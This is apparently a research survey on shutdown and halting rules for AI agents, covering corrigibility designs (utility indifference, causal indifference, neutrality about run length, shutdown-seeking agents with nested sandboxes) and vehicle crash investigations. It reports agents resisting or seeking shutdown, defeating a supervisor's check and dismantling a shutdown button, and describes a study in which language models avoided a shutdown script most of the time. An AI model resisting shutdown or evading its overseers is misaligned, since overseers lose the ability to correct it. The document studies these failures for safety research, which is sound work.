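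Positive rewards reverse the incentive. A robot that earns 1 per step for up to 20 steps gets 20 by carrying on and 1 + r_e from an early stop, so it avoids the stop unless r_e is above 19. Under a halting rule, adding 2 to the reward for every step can turn a robot that triggers the stop into one that avoids it. In a task of fixed length, the same change would make no difference, because every policy would gain the same amount.

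### Tasks where survival is the goal

In some tasks, the agent only has to avoid the stop. *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moazami and Doerschuk, 2020) gives the example of CartPole, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The episode ends if the pole tilts too far or the cart strays too far from the centre, and the agent earns more reward the longer the episode lasts.

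Their method models danger instead of rewards. After each failure, it assigns a danger of 1 to the final state and a lower danger to the states just before it. If the danger falls by a tenth per step, the state five steps earlier gets 0.59. States well before the failure get zero. The agent then predicts where each action would lead and picks the action with the least dangerous result. In simulation, this method learned to balance the pole in fewer steps than the standard algorithms they compared it with.

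The method draws half of its training data on danger from the last steps before a failure, so much of the training focuses on scenarios near the limit. But it assigns every failure a danger of 1, regardless of severity.

### Learning what an overseer tolerates

The agent may also not know why it was stopped. A passenger in a self-driving car might take over because the ride is uncomfortable, without explaining what was wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies how an agent can infer the reason from the stops alone.

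Their terminated MDP gives every action in every state a hidden cost. The costs add up to a running total C, and at each step the episode ends with probability

ρ(C − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The constant b sets how tolerant the overseer is. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and none after a stop. The experiments used b = 6, which gives the following probabilities.

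| Total cost so far | Chance of a stop at each step | Average steps until the stop, if the total stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 404 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 21 |
| 6 | 50% | 2 |
| 9 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 12 | 99.8% | 1.002 |

The probability changes most around a total of 6 and hardly at all above 9. Tennenholtz and colleagues show that, if costs are never negative, a planner can treat all totals above a certain level as equal with little error. By their formula, that level is about 17 for an episode of 100 steps and an error of at most 1 in total reward. The planner could then treat a total of 17 million the same as a total of 17, much as a planner with a capped value function does.

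The agent learns the hidden costs from every step, not only from the stops, because a step without a stop is evidence that the total cost is still low. Three neural networks estimate the cost of each action, and the agent uses the lowest estimate, which encourages it to try actions whose cost is still uncertain. The agent also treats the running total as part of its state. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, when the costs are known, the state and the total are enough to choose the best action, so the agent doesn't need to remember the whole episode.

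The estimated total then determines how much the agent discounts the future:

Q(s,a,C) = r(s,a) + [1 − ρ(C − b)] × E[Q(s′,a′,C′)].

Q is the expected total reward after action a in state s, and C′ is the total cost including that of the next action. The term in square brackets changes with the total cost, unlike an ordinary discount factor. It is 0.9975 when the total cost is zero and 0.5 when it is 6.

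The threat of a stop deters the agent less as costs build up. An agent that earns 1 per step and whose total cost stays at zero can expect to collect about 403 more after the current step. At a total cost of 9, it can expect only 0.05 more, so it has almost nothing to lose from another costly action. In the experiments, old costs dropped out of the total after about 30 decisions, which gave the agent some reason to wait.

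### Driving and arcade games

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested their method, TermPG, in a five-lane driving game that rewarded the agent for overtaking other cars. In one version, each coin the agent collected added 1 to the hidden cost.

In a second version, the stops came from a model of human judgement. Five people watched recorded drives and ended them when the driving became uncomfortable, often because the car kept switching lanes for no apparent reason. The researchers trained the model on 512 of these endings. They also added hidden costs to four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Space Invaders, for example, an enemy bullet that narrowly missed the player counted as a cost.

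The table shows average total reward over five runs. The first column gives the best result from three ordinary methods, one of which applied a fixed penalty for every stop.

| Task | Best ordinary method | TermPG | TermPG with a fixed penalty for a stop | TermPG with a penalty for estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, coins | 5.9 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Driving, human judgement | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
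| Space Invaders | 7.6 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 8.2 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

TermPG scored higher than the best ordinary method on all six tasks, although some gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. It scored lower on every task when the researchers replaced its changing discount with a constant one, so the changing discount seems to help. Because the scores measure only reward, they show that the agents learned to earn more under the threat of a stop, but not how many coins they collected or how many bullets nearly hit them.

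### Are survival and reward aligned?

Tennenholtz and colleagues argue that avoiding termination and maximising reward only appear to conflict, because an agent that survives longer can collect more reward. This is true in their model to the extent that stopping can never benefit the agent, since rewards are never negative and a stopped agent gets zero. It would be false for the robot that loses 1 per step.

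Even with positive rewards, the best policy doesn't always minimise the chance of a stop. Suppose one driving style earns 1 per step with a 1% chance of a stop at each step, and another earns 3 with a 2% chance. The expected totals are about 100 and 150, so the agent chooses the second style, although the overseer is twice as likely to stop it at each step.

The deterrent also depends on how much reward is left to collect. In an episode of fixed length, the agent has a strong reason to avoid a harmful action at the first step, because a stop there forfeits almost all the reward. It has no reason to avoid the same action at the last step, because a stop after that step forfeits nothing.

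A more basic limitation is that the agent learns only what the overseer objects to. If a passenger reacts to sudden lane changes but never notices the car following others too closely, the agent will learn that following closely carries no penalty. An overseer who stopped the car equally often for mild discomfort and serious danger would also teach the agent to treat the two alike.

A direct penalty for the estimated cost would tie the agent's objective more closely to avoiding the harm, provided that the estimates reflect the harm. In the tests, this penalty raised the reward from 8.3 to 11.8 with human judgement but cut it from 8.2 to 2.3 in Breakout. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend tuning such penalties for each task.

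### Learning as if no stop will come

Sometimes the designer doesn't want stops to affect what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These shutdowns lower the average reward for going out to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, even though the designer considers carrying boxes in more important.

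Other designs try to make an agent neutral about being shut down, whereas Orseau and Armstrong change how the agent learns from an interruption. They treat it as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy rather than an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a fixed policy, such as standing still. They call an agent safely interruptible if its ordinary policy still becomes the one that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

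Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of future actions. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, moves its estimate for an action towards

r + γ × (highest estimated value of any next action).

Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, moves it towards

r + γ × (estimated value of the next action actually taken).

With no discounting, Q-learning values going outside at 1 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is carrying a box. Sarsa includes the shutdowns, so it values going outside at 0.5. Therefore, only Q-learning is safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a variant called Safe Sarsa, which uses the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one forced on it.

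Two conditions restrict the proof's use for halting rules. The agent has to try every action in every state repeatedly, and the stop therefore can't work every time during learning. Orseau and Armstrong let the stop's reliability rise towards 100%. One schedule they allow makes it work with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is a constant of at most 1. With c = 1, the stop works 99% of the time after 10,000 visits but only 90% after 100. A smaller c would make it more reliable but slow down exploration. Under this schedule, the stop is least reliable in rarely visited states, which may include the most dangerous ones.

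For both algorithms, they also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This excludes dead ends such as a fall down a staircase, where a missed stop would do the most lasting damage.

### Overridden actions

A supervisor can also replace a single action, as when a guardrail blocks a command. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the earlier analysis to any situation where the executed action may differ from the one the policy chose, including supervisor interventions, faulty motors and physical damage. Their model is an MDP that also specifies the probability that each action will be executed, given the state and the agent's policy.

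They compare four learning algorithms. Virtual Sarsa works like Safe Sarsa, and empirical Sarsa is the ordinary version.

| Algorithm | What it uses to judge an action | Effect of overrides on what it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best next action | None |
| Virtual Sarsa | The next action its own policy would choose | None |
| Empirical Sarsa | The next action actually executed | It accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action |
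| Evolution strategies | The total reward of the whole policy | It accounts for all overrides |

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learn the policy that would be best if nobody ever overrode them. The proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each state-action pair and try each pair repeatedly, so they don't directly apply to large neural networks. Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward, so overrides affect them like anything else that changes the reward. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search directly for a policy could easily be made safely interruptible.

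An agent that ignores overrides can keep losing reward indefinitely. In one test, a supervisor made the agent abort whenever it expected the agent to exploit a flaw in the reward. The permitted action earned 2 and an abort lost 3. In all 100 training runs, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, which ignore overrides, ended up attempting the forbidden action. Langlois and Everitt see an advantage in this, because repeated attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. Some of the algorithms that account for overrides learned to defeat the supervisor's check.

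An agent that ignores overrides also ignores damage to itself. In another test, the agent could pick up a small reward by drinking whisky on the way to its goal, but drinking it made many of the agent's later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while those trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it.

The designer can change this by recording in the training data the action that the agent chose rather than the one it carried out. The drunken stumbling then becomes part of how the world responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Likewise, if a halting rule ends the episode and assigns a termination reward, Q-learning treats the stop as part of the world. It will then trigger or avoid the stop, as the robot 20 steps from its goal does.

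Recording the stop as an override can preserve the weight of severe scenarios. In the three-scenario example, an agent that ignored the stop would count the extreme scenario at its full contribution of 10 instead of 0.2. This works only if the reward includes the harm and the agent has seen enough of what happens beyond the limit to estimate it. The agent would also be too cautious if the stop was reliable.

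### Plans that pass by mistake

A halting rule can also favour harmful plans even when the planner has learned nothing about the stop. The rule selects plans by their predicted losses, so it can let through harmful plans whose losses the predictor happens to underestimate.

Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans, each with a true loss of 120, and the limit is 100. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A plan passes if its prediction is at least two standard deviations too low, which happens about 2.3% of the time, so about two plans should pass. Their average predicted loss is about 96, but each will lose 120.

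The predictor may look reliable in tests on single plans because it correctly rejects almost 98% of them, but the chance that at least one of the 100 plans passes is about 90%. The more plans the planner generates, the more of these mistakes it finds.

The share of bad plans among those that pass depends on the mix of good and bad plans the planner proposes. If it proposes 10 good plans, each with a true loss of 80, alongside the 100 bad ones, almost all the good plans pass, and about 19% of the plans that pass are bad. With 1,000 bad plans instead of 100, the share rises to 70%. If the bad plans are also faster or cheaper, a planner that picks the most attractive plan within the limit will tend to choose a bad one.

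*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related problem in decision analysis. If someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, the result will on average be worse than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased. In the paper's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85.

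A planner that picked the plan with the lowest predicted loss among the 100 would also expect a loss of about 95 but incur 120. In a correction to the paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) revised some of their figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart. Similarly, if the errors stay the same size, a plan whose true loss is far above the limit will rarely pass.

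Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the average for similar options. Suppose the planner knows that true losses in this kind of job average 120, and that true losses and prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 10. The adjusted loss is then halfway between the prediction and 120. A prediction of 96 becomes 108, which is over the limit of 100, and a plan passes only if its prediction is 80 or less.

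The adjustment assumes that errors are about the same size for every plan, which may not be true of the most severe plans. If the predictor misses the hazard in 8% of plans with a loss of 5,000, plans with that loss pass about three and a half times as often as plans with a loss of 120 do without the adjustment. The adjustment might not catch the ones it misses. If the predictor gave one of them a loss of 60, the adjustment would raise it only to 90, and the plan would still pass.

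## Does an agent that is indifferent to shutdown prepare for it?

An agent built with utility indifference, the best-known design, does not prepare for shutdown. It shuts down when told to, but it won't give up anything beforehand to make the shutdown safer, however much damage an unprepared shutdown would do. Later designs give the agent some reason to prepare, though each has drawbacks.

Most of this research studies a shutdown button that people can press whenever they like. A risk limit depends on a predicted loss, which the agent's own behaviour affects, so some of the results don't carry over.

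### Why an agent should neither resist nor seek a stop

The robots in the previous section either triggered the stop or avoided it, depending on the termination reward. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study the same problem for an agent capable enough to disable its shutdown button or deceive the people who control it. They want an agent that

- shuts down when someone presses the button
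- doesn't try to prevent the press
- doesn't try to cause it
- builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too
- otherwise pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for shutting down rarely makes an agent indifferent to shutdown. Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 from finishing its task, and there is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 80, leaving the button alone gives 94 on average. Giving up 1 to cut the chance of a press to 5% gives 98, so the agent interferes. If shutdown is worth 120, leaving the button alone gives 106, while giving up 1 to raise the chance to 90% gives 117. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent in this position might do deliberate harm so that people shut it down.

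A shutdown reward of 100 would remove both incentives, but only while the agent's prospects stay the same. An agent that won the lottery would have more to lose from a shutdown, so the reward has to change with the agent's expectations.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives, with a person ready to detonate them if the AI turns against humanity. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator first. Armstrong proposes making the AI value being blown up as much as not being blown up.

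He ties the detonation to a random event X. Take all the worlds that share the same history up to that event, and call them E₁ if X happens and E₀ if it doesn't. In every world where X happens, the AI's utility u changes to

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where U is the average utility over a set of worlds. The correction subtracts what the AI would expect if X happened and adds what it would expect otherwise. Armstrong proves that the probability of X then has no effect on the AI's earlier decisions.

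He recommends a quantum measurement for X because its probability stays constant. The correction also fails if the AI knows in advance that X is certain, since it would have to average over an empty set of worlds. A risk limit routinely creates this problem because two runs with the same history normally have the same predicted loss. The rule therefore stops both or neither, so there is no matching set E₀ to supply the compensation.

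Soares and colleagues use a simpler model with three steps. The agent takes an action a₁, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. Its normal utility U_N describes its task, and its shutdown utility U_S describes how well it shuts down. The combined utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does.

The compensating term f is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁].

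If somebody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_S | pressed; a₁] + f(a₁). The two shutdown terms cancel, which leaves E[U_N | not pressed; a₁]. This is also what it expects if nobody presses, so the probability of a press drops out:

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁].

Before anyone presses the button, the agent therefore behaves exactly as if it had only its normal goal and believed that nobody ever would. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a separate approach, called ignorance, that gives the agent this belief directly, and cites a proof by Armstrong that indifference and ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense. The interruptible learners in the previous section likewise learn as if they will not be stopped again.

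After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent can no longer affect f, so it maximises U_S. It shuts down as well as its existing preparations allow.

### A safe shutdown for a price of 1

Suppose preparing for a safe shutdown reduces the outcome's value by 1, whether or not the shutdown happens. The chance of a shutdown is 0.3, and an unprepared shutdown reduces the value by 50. Finishing the task adds 100.

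| | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if not stopped | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown utility if stopped | −50 | −1 |
| Expected utility without compensation | 55 | 69 |
| Compensating term f | 150 | 100 |
| Compensated utility if stopped | 100 | 99 |
| Expected utility with compensation | 100 | 99 |

An ordinary maximiser gives up 1 to save an average of 15. The indifferent agent refuses to prepare because f compensates it for the damage, so preparing would only lose it 1. If an unprepared shutdown lost 50 million, f would rise to 50,000,100 and the agent would still refuse.

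This is worse than the capped planner's neglect of severity, because here the loss actually happens. The capped planner also counted the loss from stopping, whereas a fully compensated agent gives it no weight.

However, the ordinary maximiser isn't a satisfactory alternative. It prepares for shutdown because it accounts for what it would lose, and for the same reason it would give up as much as 31 to ensure it never shut down.

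Soares and colleagues prove that this failure is general. The agent prefers the action with the higher normal utility, no matter how small the gain or how large the loss at shutdown. In their example, an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site would accept no inconvenience to make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the button. They conclude that the design completely fails their requirement about other machines, and that the fault seems hard to fix because the compensation is central to the method.

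They don't think the agent should devote unlimited resources to protecting its ability to shut down either, since it might then waste them checking the button over and over. They leave open how much it should be willing to use. They report that Armstrong's later version of indifference avoids this particular failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

Even a small benefit can lead an agent that is indifferent to shutdown to dismantle its shutdown button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes that an agent with a simple form of indifference might find another use for the button's physical or computing resources.

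### Moving bad outcomes into the shutdown branch

The same cancellation gives the agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown when things go badly. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would value this plan at 10, although the arm does not affect the coin.

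A risk limit would automatically have the same effect as the arm, because it stops the agent in scenarios that are going badly. Suppose one project is certain to earn 50, and another has a 10% chance of earning 100 and a 90% chance of heading for a large loss that triggers the rule. With this kind of compensation, the agent would value the risky project at 100 and choose it.

The proof requires only a probability of a button press for each action. People don't have to press the button at will, so the proof also covers a rule that usually stops risky projects. But indifference is more dangerous under such a rule, because designers want the agent to avoid situations that would trigger a risk limit, even though they don't want it to manipulate its overseers into leaving it on.

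### Imagining that the stop happens anyway

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) compares utility indifference with causal indifference, a variant Taylor proposed in 2016. The causally indifferent agent evaluates its plan in two imagined cases, one in which it receives a shutdown instruction and one in which it doesn't. It gives the two cases fixed weights and ignores any influence its actions have on which one occurs.

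If the shutdown case has a weight of 0.3, the values in the example are again 55 without preparation and 69 with it, so this agent prepares. It would prepare at any weight above 2%, and a larger possible loss would justify more preparation. But it has no reason to spend resources on blocking the instruction, because nothing it does changes the weights.

However, the imagined case is a poor match for a risk limit, because the agent imagines a stop at an arbitrary moment, while a risk limit stops it when conditions are already dangerous. In the example with three scenarios, the extreme scenario accounts for one in eleven of the stops the rule makes, but it would account for only one in 500 of the imagined stops if the agent imagined one in every job. The agent would therefore prepare mainly to stop in calm conditions. A delivery robot might learn to park neatly on the pavement but not to brake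 on the wet ramp.

Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed. They propose adding explicit constraints, including one they call caution, which requires that shutting the agent down would not leave people worse off on average than a neutral baseline. Caution directly requires some preparation, but because it only limits the average harm, an agent could satisfy it even if a rare shutdown would do great damage. Checking the constraint also requires knowing what people value.

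*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes another design meant to stop an agent from building machines that can't be shut down. According to the paper, the design meets all its requirements only under several conditions, including some physical safeguards in how the agent is built.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley takes a different approach, which Thorstad (2026) describes and criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley starts from a theorem about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press more likely or make it less likely. If the agent prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the one it expects with a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results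 of interfering with the button.

Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference about when it is shut down. The agent can prefer one trajectory (a complete run of events) to another only if both have the same length. It can prefer collecting three coins in ten steps to collecting two in ten steps, but it has no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of twenty.

Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds. They measured neutrality by how evenly a policy π spreads its probability over the possible lengths l:

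Neutrality(π) = −Σₗ Pr(L = l | π) log₂ Pr(L = l | π).

The score is highest when all lengths are equally likely. A second score, usefulness, divides the coins the policy collects at each length by the most it could have collected at that length. It then averages these fractions, weighted by how often each length occurs. Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

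### Does the neutral agent prepare?

Whether the agent prepares for shutdown depends on how it weighs runs of different lengths, because preparing improves the result in runs that end early and slightly worsens it in full-length runs. The preference condition alone doesn't determine this weighting, but the usefulness score provides one way to set it.

Suppose a full-length run is worth 100 coins without preparation and 99 with it. If the agent is stopped early, it gets nothing without preparation and 49 coins with it. With a 30% chance of an early stop, usefulness is 0.7 without preparation and 0.993 with it. An agent that maximises usefulness therefore prepares, unlike the agent with compensated utility.

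But the agent can still neglect a rare and severe stop. Suppose the chance of an early stop is only 0.1%, but preparing for it would save a million coins. Preparing costs about 1 coin on average and saves about 1,000, yet it lowers usefulness from 0.999 to about 0.99, because the score counts only the fraction of coins lost at each length. A total loss counts the same whether it is 49 coins or a million. The neglect comes from the score rather than from Thornley's condition, which would allow a different average that took the size of the loss into account.

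The condition also explains why a neutral agent wouldn't pay to interfere with its shutdown. Suppose an early stop leaves the agent with 50 coins and a full run with 100. Blocking the stop costs 1 coin and cuts the chance of an early stop from 30% to 5%. An ordinary agent would block it, because its average would rise from 85 coins to 96.5. A neutral agent wouldn't, because blocking leaves it with one coin fewer whether the run is short or full, and it gains nothing from making the full run more likely. Blocking would lower its usefulness from 1 to about 0.99.

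This argument depends on the agent having to give something up to interfere with its shutdown. If it could delay shutdown without giving anything up, it would have no reason not to, and an agent trained for maximum neutrality would delay about half the time.

### The cost in performance

Thorstad's main objection to this design is that the agent can often do more good in longer runs. In his example, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can add three more by moving onto a button. A standard agent learns to press the button and collect more coins, while a neutral agent randomises between the short and the long game. If the short game offered 1 coin and the long one 100, the neutral agent would average 50.5 coins and still get a perfect usefulness score. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs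 from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. That person's reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

His objection is even stronger for a risk limit. Neutrality about run length keeps an agent from interfering with people's decision to press a shutdown button, but under a risk limit the usual way to make a run longer is to behave safely. By this measure, a robot that drives recklessly and halts after 10 steps could be just as useful as a careful one that completes 20. Harm within those 10 steps could still lower its score, but the early stop itself wouldn't deter it from driving recklessly.

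### How hard is the shutdown problem?

Thorstad also questions whether such demanding solutions are needed. He argues that Thornley's theorem leaves out what happens when a person asks the agent to stop. The request is evidence that continuing might be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also value complying in itself. He compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

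*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses this idea mathematically. An agent can have a reason to preserve its off switch if it is uncertain about the value of its actions and treats a person's decision to switch it off as information about that value. Such an agent would also have the same reason to prepare for shutdown as an ordinary maximiser, since it counts damage after a shutdown like any other damage. However, Carey and Everitt note that it may ignore instructions if the person is not very rational or if its starting beliefs are wrong.

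A person's request to shut down gives the agent a reason to comply because the person may know something the agent doesn't. A risk limit based on the agent's own prediction gives the agent no new information, so it would have this reason to comply only if the prediction came from a separate system.

Experiments on whether models resist shutdown have had mixed results. Thorstad describes a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models solved a series of maths problems and learned partway through that their next step would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a separate study, clearer instructions about how to shut down removed the resistance in the three models tested.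 Neither result shows how a model would behave if continuing its task would do severe harm, because the task was harmless.

### Why a bonus for obeying is not enough

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon accept that the problem is serious and argue that an ordinary utility scale can't solve it. On such a scale, the designer has to give the agent a bonus γ for following the shutdown instruction. If disobeying could improve the result of a task by at most 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. But with three such tasks at stake, disobeying could gain 30, so the agent would disobey. The same problem arises with any fixed bonus once enough tasks are at stake.

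An infinite bonus for obedience doesn't help, because every plan in which the agent obeys would then have infinite utility, and the agent couldn't tell the good ones from the bad.

Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares plans by whether they follow the instruction and considers their value for the task only to break ties. The infinite-penalty model of Kolobov and colleagues uses the same kind of ranking.

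This makes disobedience unacceptable to the agent whatever it would gain, but it doesn't make the agent prepare for shutdown. The design requires the agent's preferences between tasks to be the same whether or not it receives a shutdown instruction. In the example above, preparing is better if the shutdown comes and worse if it doesn't, so a single ranking of tasks can't represent the value of preparing. Benavoli and colleagues leave safe shutdown to the surrounding infrastructure, such as a qualified pilot who takes over when an autopilot switches off.

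They assume a clear human instruction and say that strict priorities are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. If "do not kill" came first, an agent might refuse to drive, because every journey carries some risk of killing someone. A rule that gave absolute priority to reducing predicted risk would have the same problem.

### An agent that wants to be shut down

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) makes shutdown the agent's main goal instead of making the agent neutral about it. An agent of modest ability can't shut itself down, so it works on its ordinary task instead, but one with dangerous abilities switches itself off. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) also proposed using shutdown-seeking as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

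In Conitzer's design, the agent runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and everything outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is weak enough that any dangerous ability should let the agent break out and reach the shutdown button just beyond it. For example, one visit to a particular public website could open the inner sandbox, so an agent that gained unrestricted access to the web could shut down immediately.

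The trigger here is the agent's ability rather than a predicted loss. Conitzer gives an informal proof that no dangerous AI would ever be built under this scheme, but it rests on four strong assumptions:

- For every dangerous set of abilities, some lower level is already enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That AI will press the button at once.
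- Developers will then stop building more powerful systems.

An agent with this goal has a strong reason to prepare for shutdown, mainly to make sure that the shutdown succeeds. Conitzer worries that the agent might first make major changes to the world, or create other AI systems to check that it really is off. He therefore wants the goal to specify a quick and graceful shutdown with little effect on anything else, which is difficult to define precisely.

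People may also be unprepared for a shutdown. Conitzer describes a powerful AI that finds a way to switch itself off only after working for so long that people have come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival. He suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves, so that any shutdown comes before people rely on the system.

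## How do halting thresholds in vehicles and AI agents treat the most severe cases?

Most halting thresholds in vehicles and AI agents treat a severe case the same as a milder one. They depend on how likely harm is, or whether a collision is avoidable, but not on how much harm would follow. Two crashes involving automated cars show that some rules respond worst in the most serious situations. In one, the car limited its braking because hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. In the other, the car pulled over with a person trapped underneath it.

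### Tempe, 2018: holding back the brakes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the limits on the car's braking.

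The driving software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require either

- braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or
- changing the braking force faster than 5 m/s³, a quantity known as jerk.

In an emergency, the software first held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. The operator got no alert when the second began. Uber used the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

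If the hazard was still there after one second and braking within the two limits could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If braking within them couldn't prevent it, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

Unlike the delivery robot's limit, this one delayed the stop when it was exceeded instead of triggering it. A hazard that already required more braking than the limit permitted would usually require even more a second later, so the car was likely to brake hard only if the hazard had eased by then.

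| Time before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle |
| 2.6 s | 44.6 mph | Reclassified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | Reclassified her as an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | Detected an emergency and began action suppression |
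| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | Ended suppression, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

The car was already slowing for a planned right turn when the emergency began. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and didn't brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

A rough calculation from these speeds suggests that the car would have hit the woman at about 30 mph instead of 39 if it had braked up to its two limits as soon as the software detected the emergency. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 22 mph, and the impact would have had less than a third of the energy of the actual one. Both figures assume that the brakes respond without delay. The design gave no value to this reduction because a collision would still have happened. A limit on the probability of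 a large loss also takes no account of how severe that loss would be.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking system, but Uber's software switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

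The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It accepted that a pause before braking may be technically reasonable in a developing system prone to false alarms. But it found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable made the tests more dangerous.

Hard stops carry some risk of their own. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The count of 25 doesn't separate sudden stops from ordinary ones.

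Uber suspended road testing the day after the crash. When testing resumed in December 2018, the software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked as hard as permitted even when that could only lessen an impact. Volvo's system stayed on, and each car carried two people. Uber reported no increase in false alarms. But Uber was testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so the lack of an increase doesn't show how the new rule would have performed at the old speed.

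Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, and the simulated car avoided the woman. The software recognised her as a pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Better detection therefore explains this result, and the new rule on unavoidable crashes would matter only when detection came too late.

### San Francisco, 2023: a stop that added harm

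On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one legal and one engineering. Koopman recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible.

The taxi could have avoided the woman completely by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it didn't send a braking command until 0.25 seconds before. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

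The software was trying to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk in this state doesn't have to be minimal.

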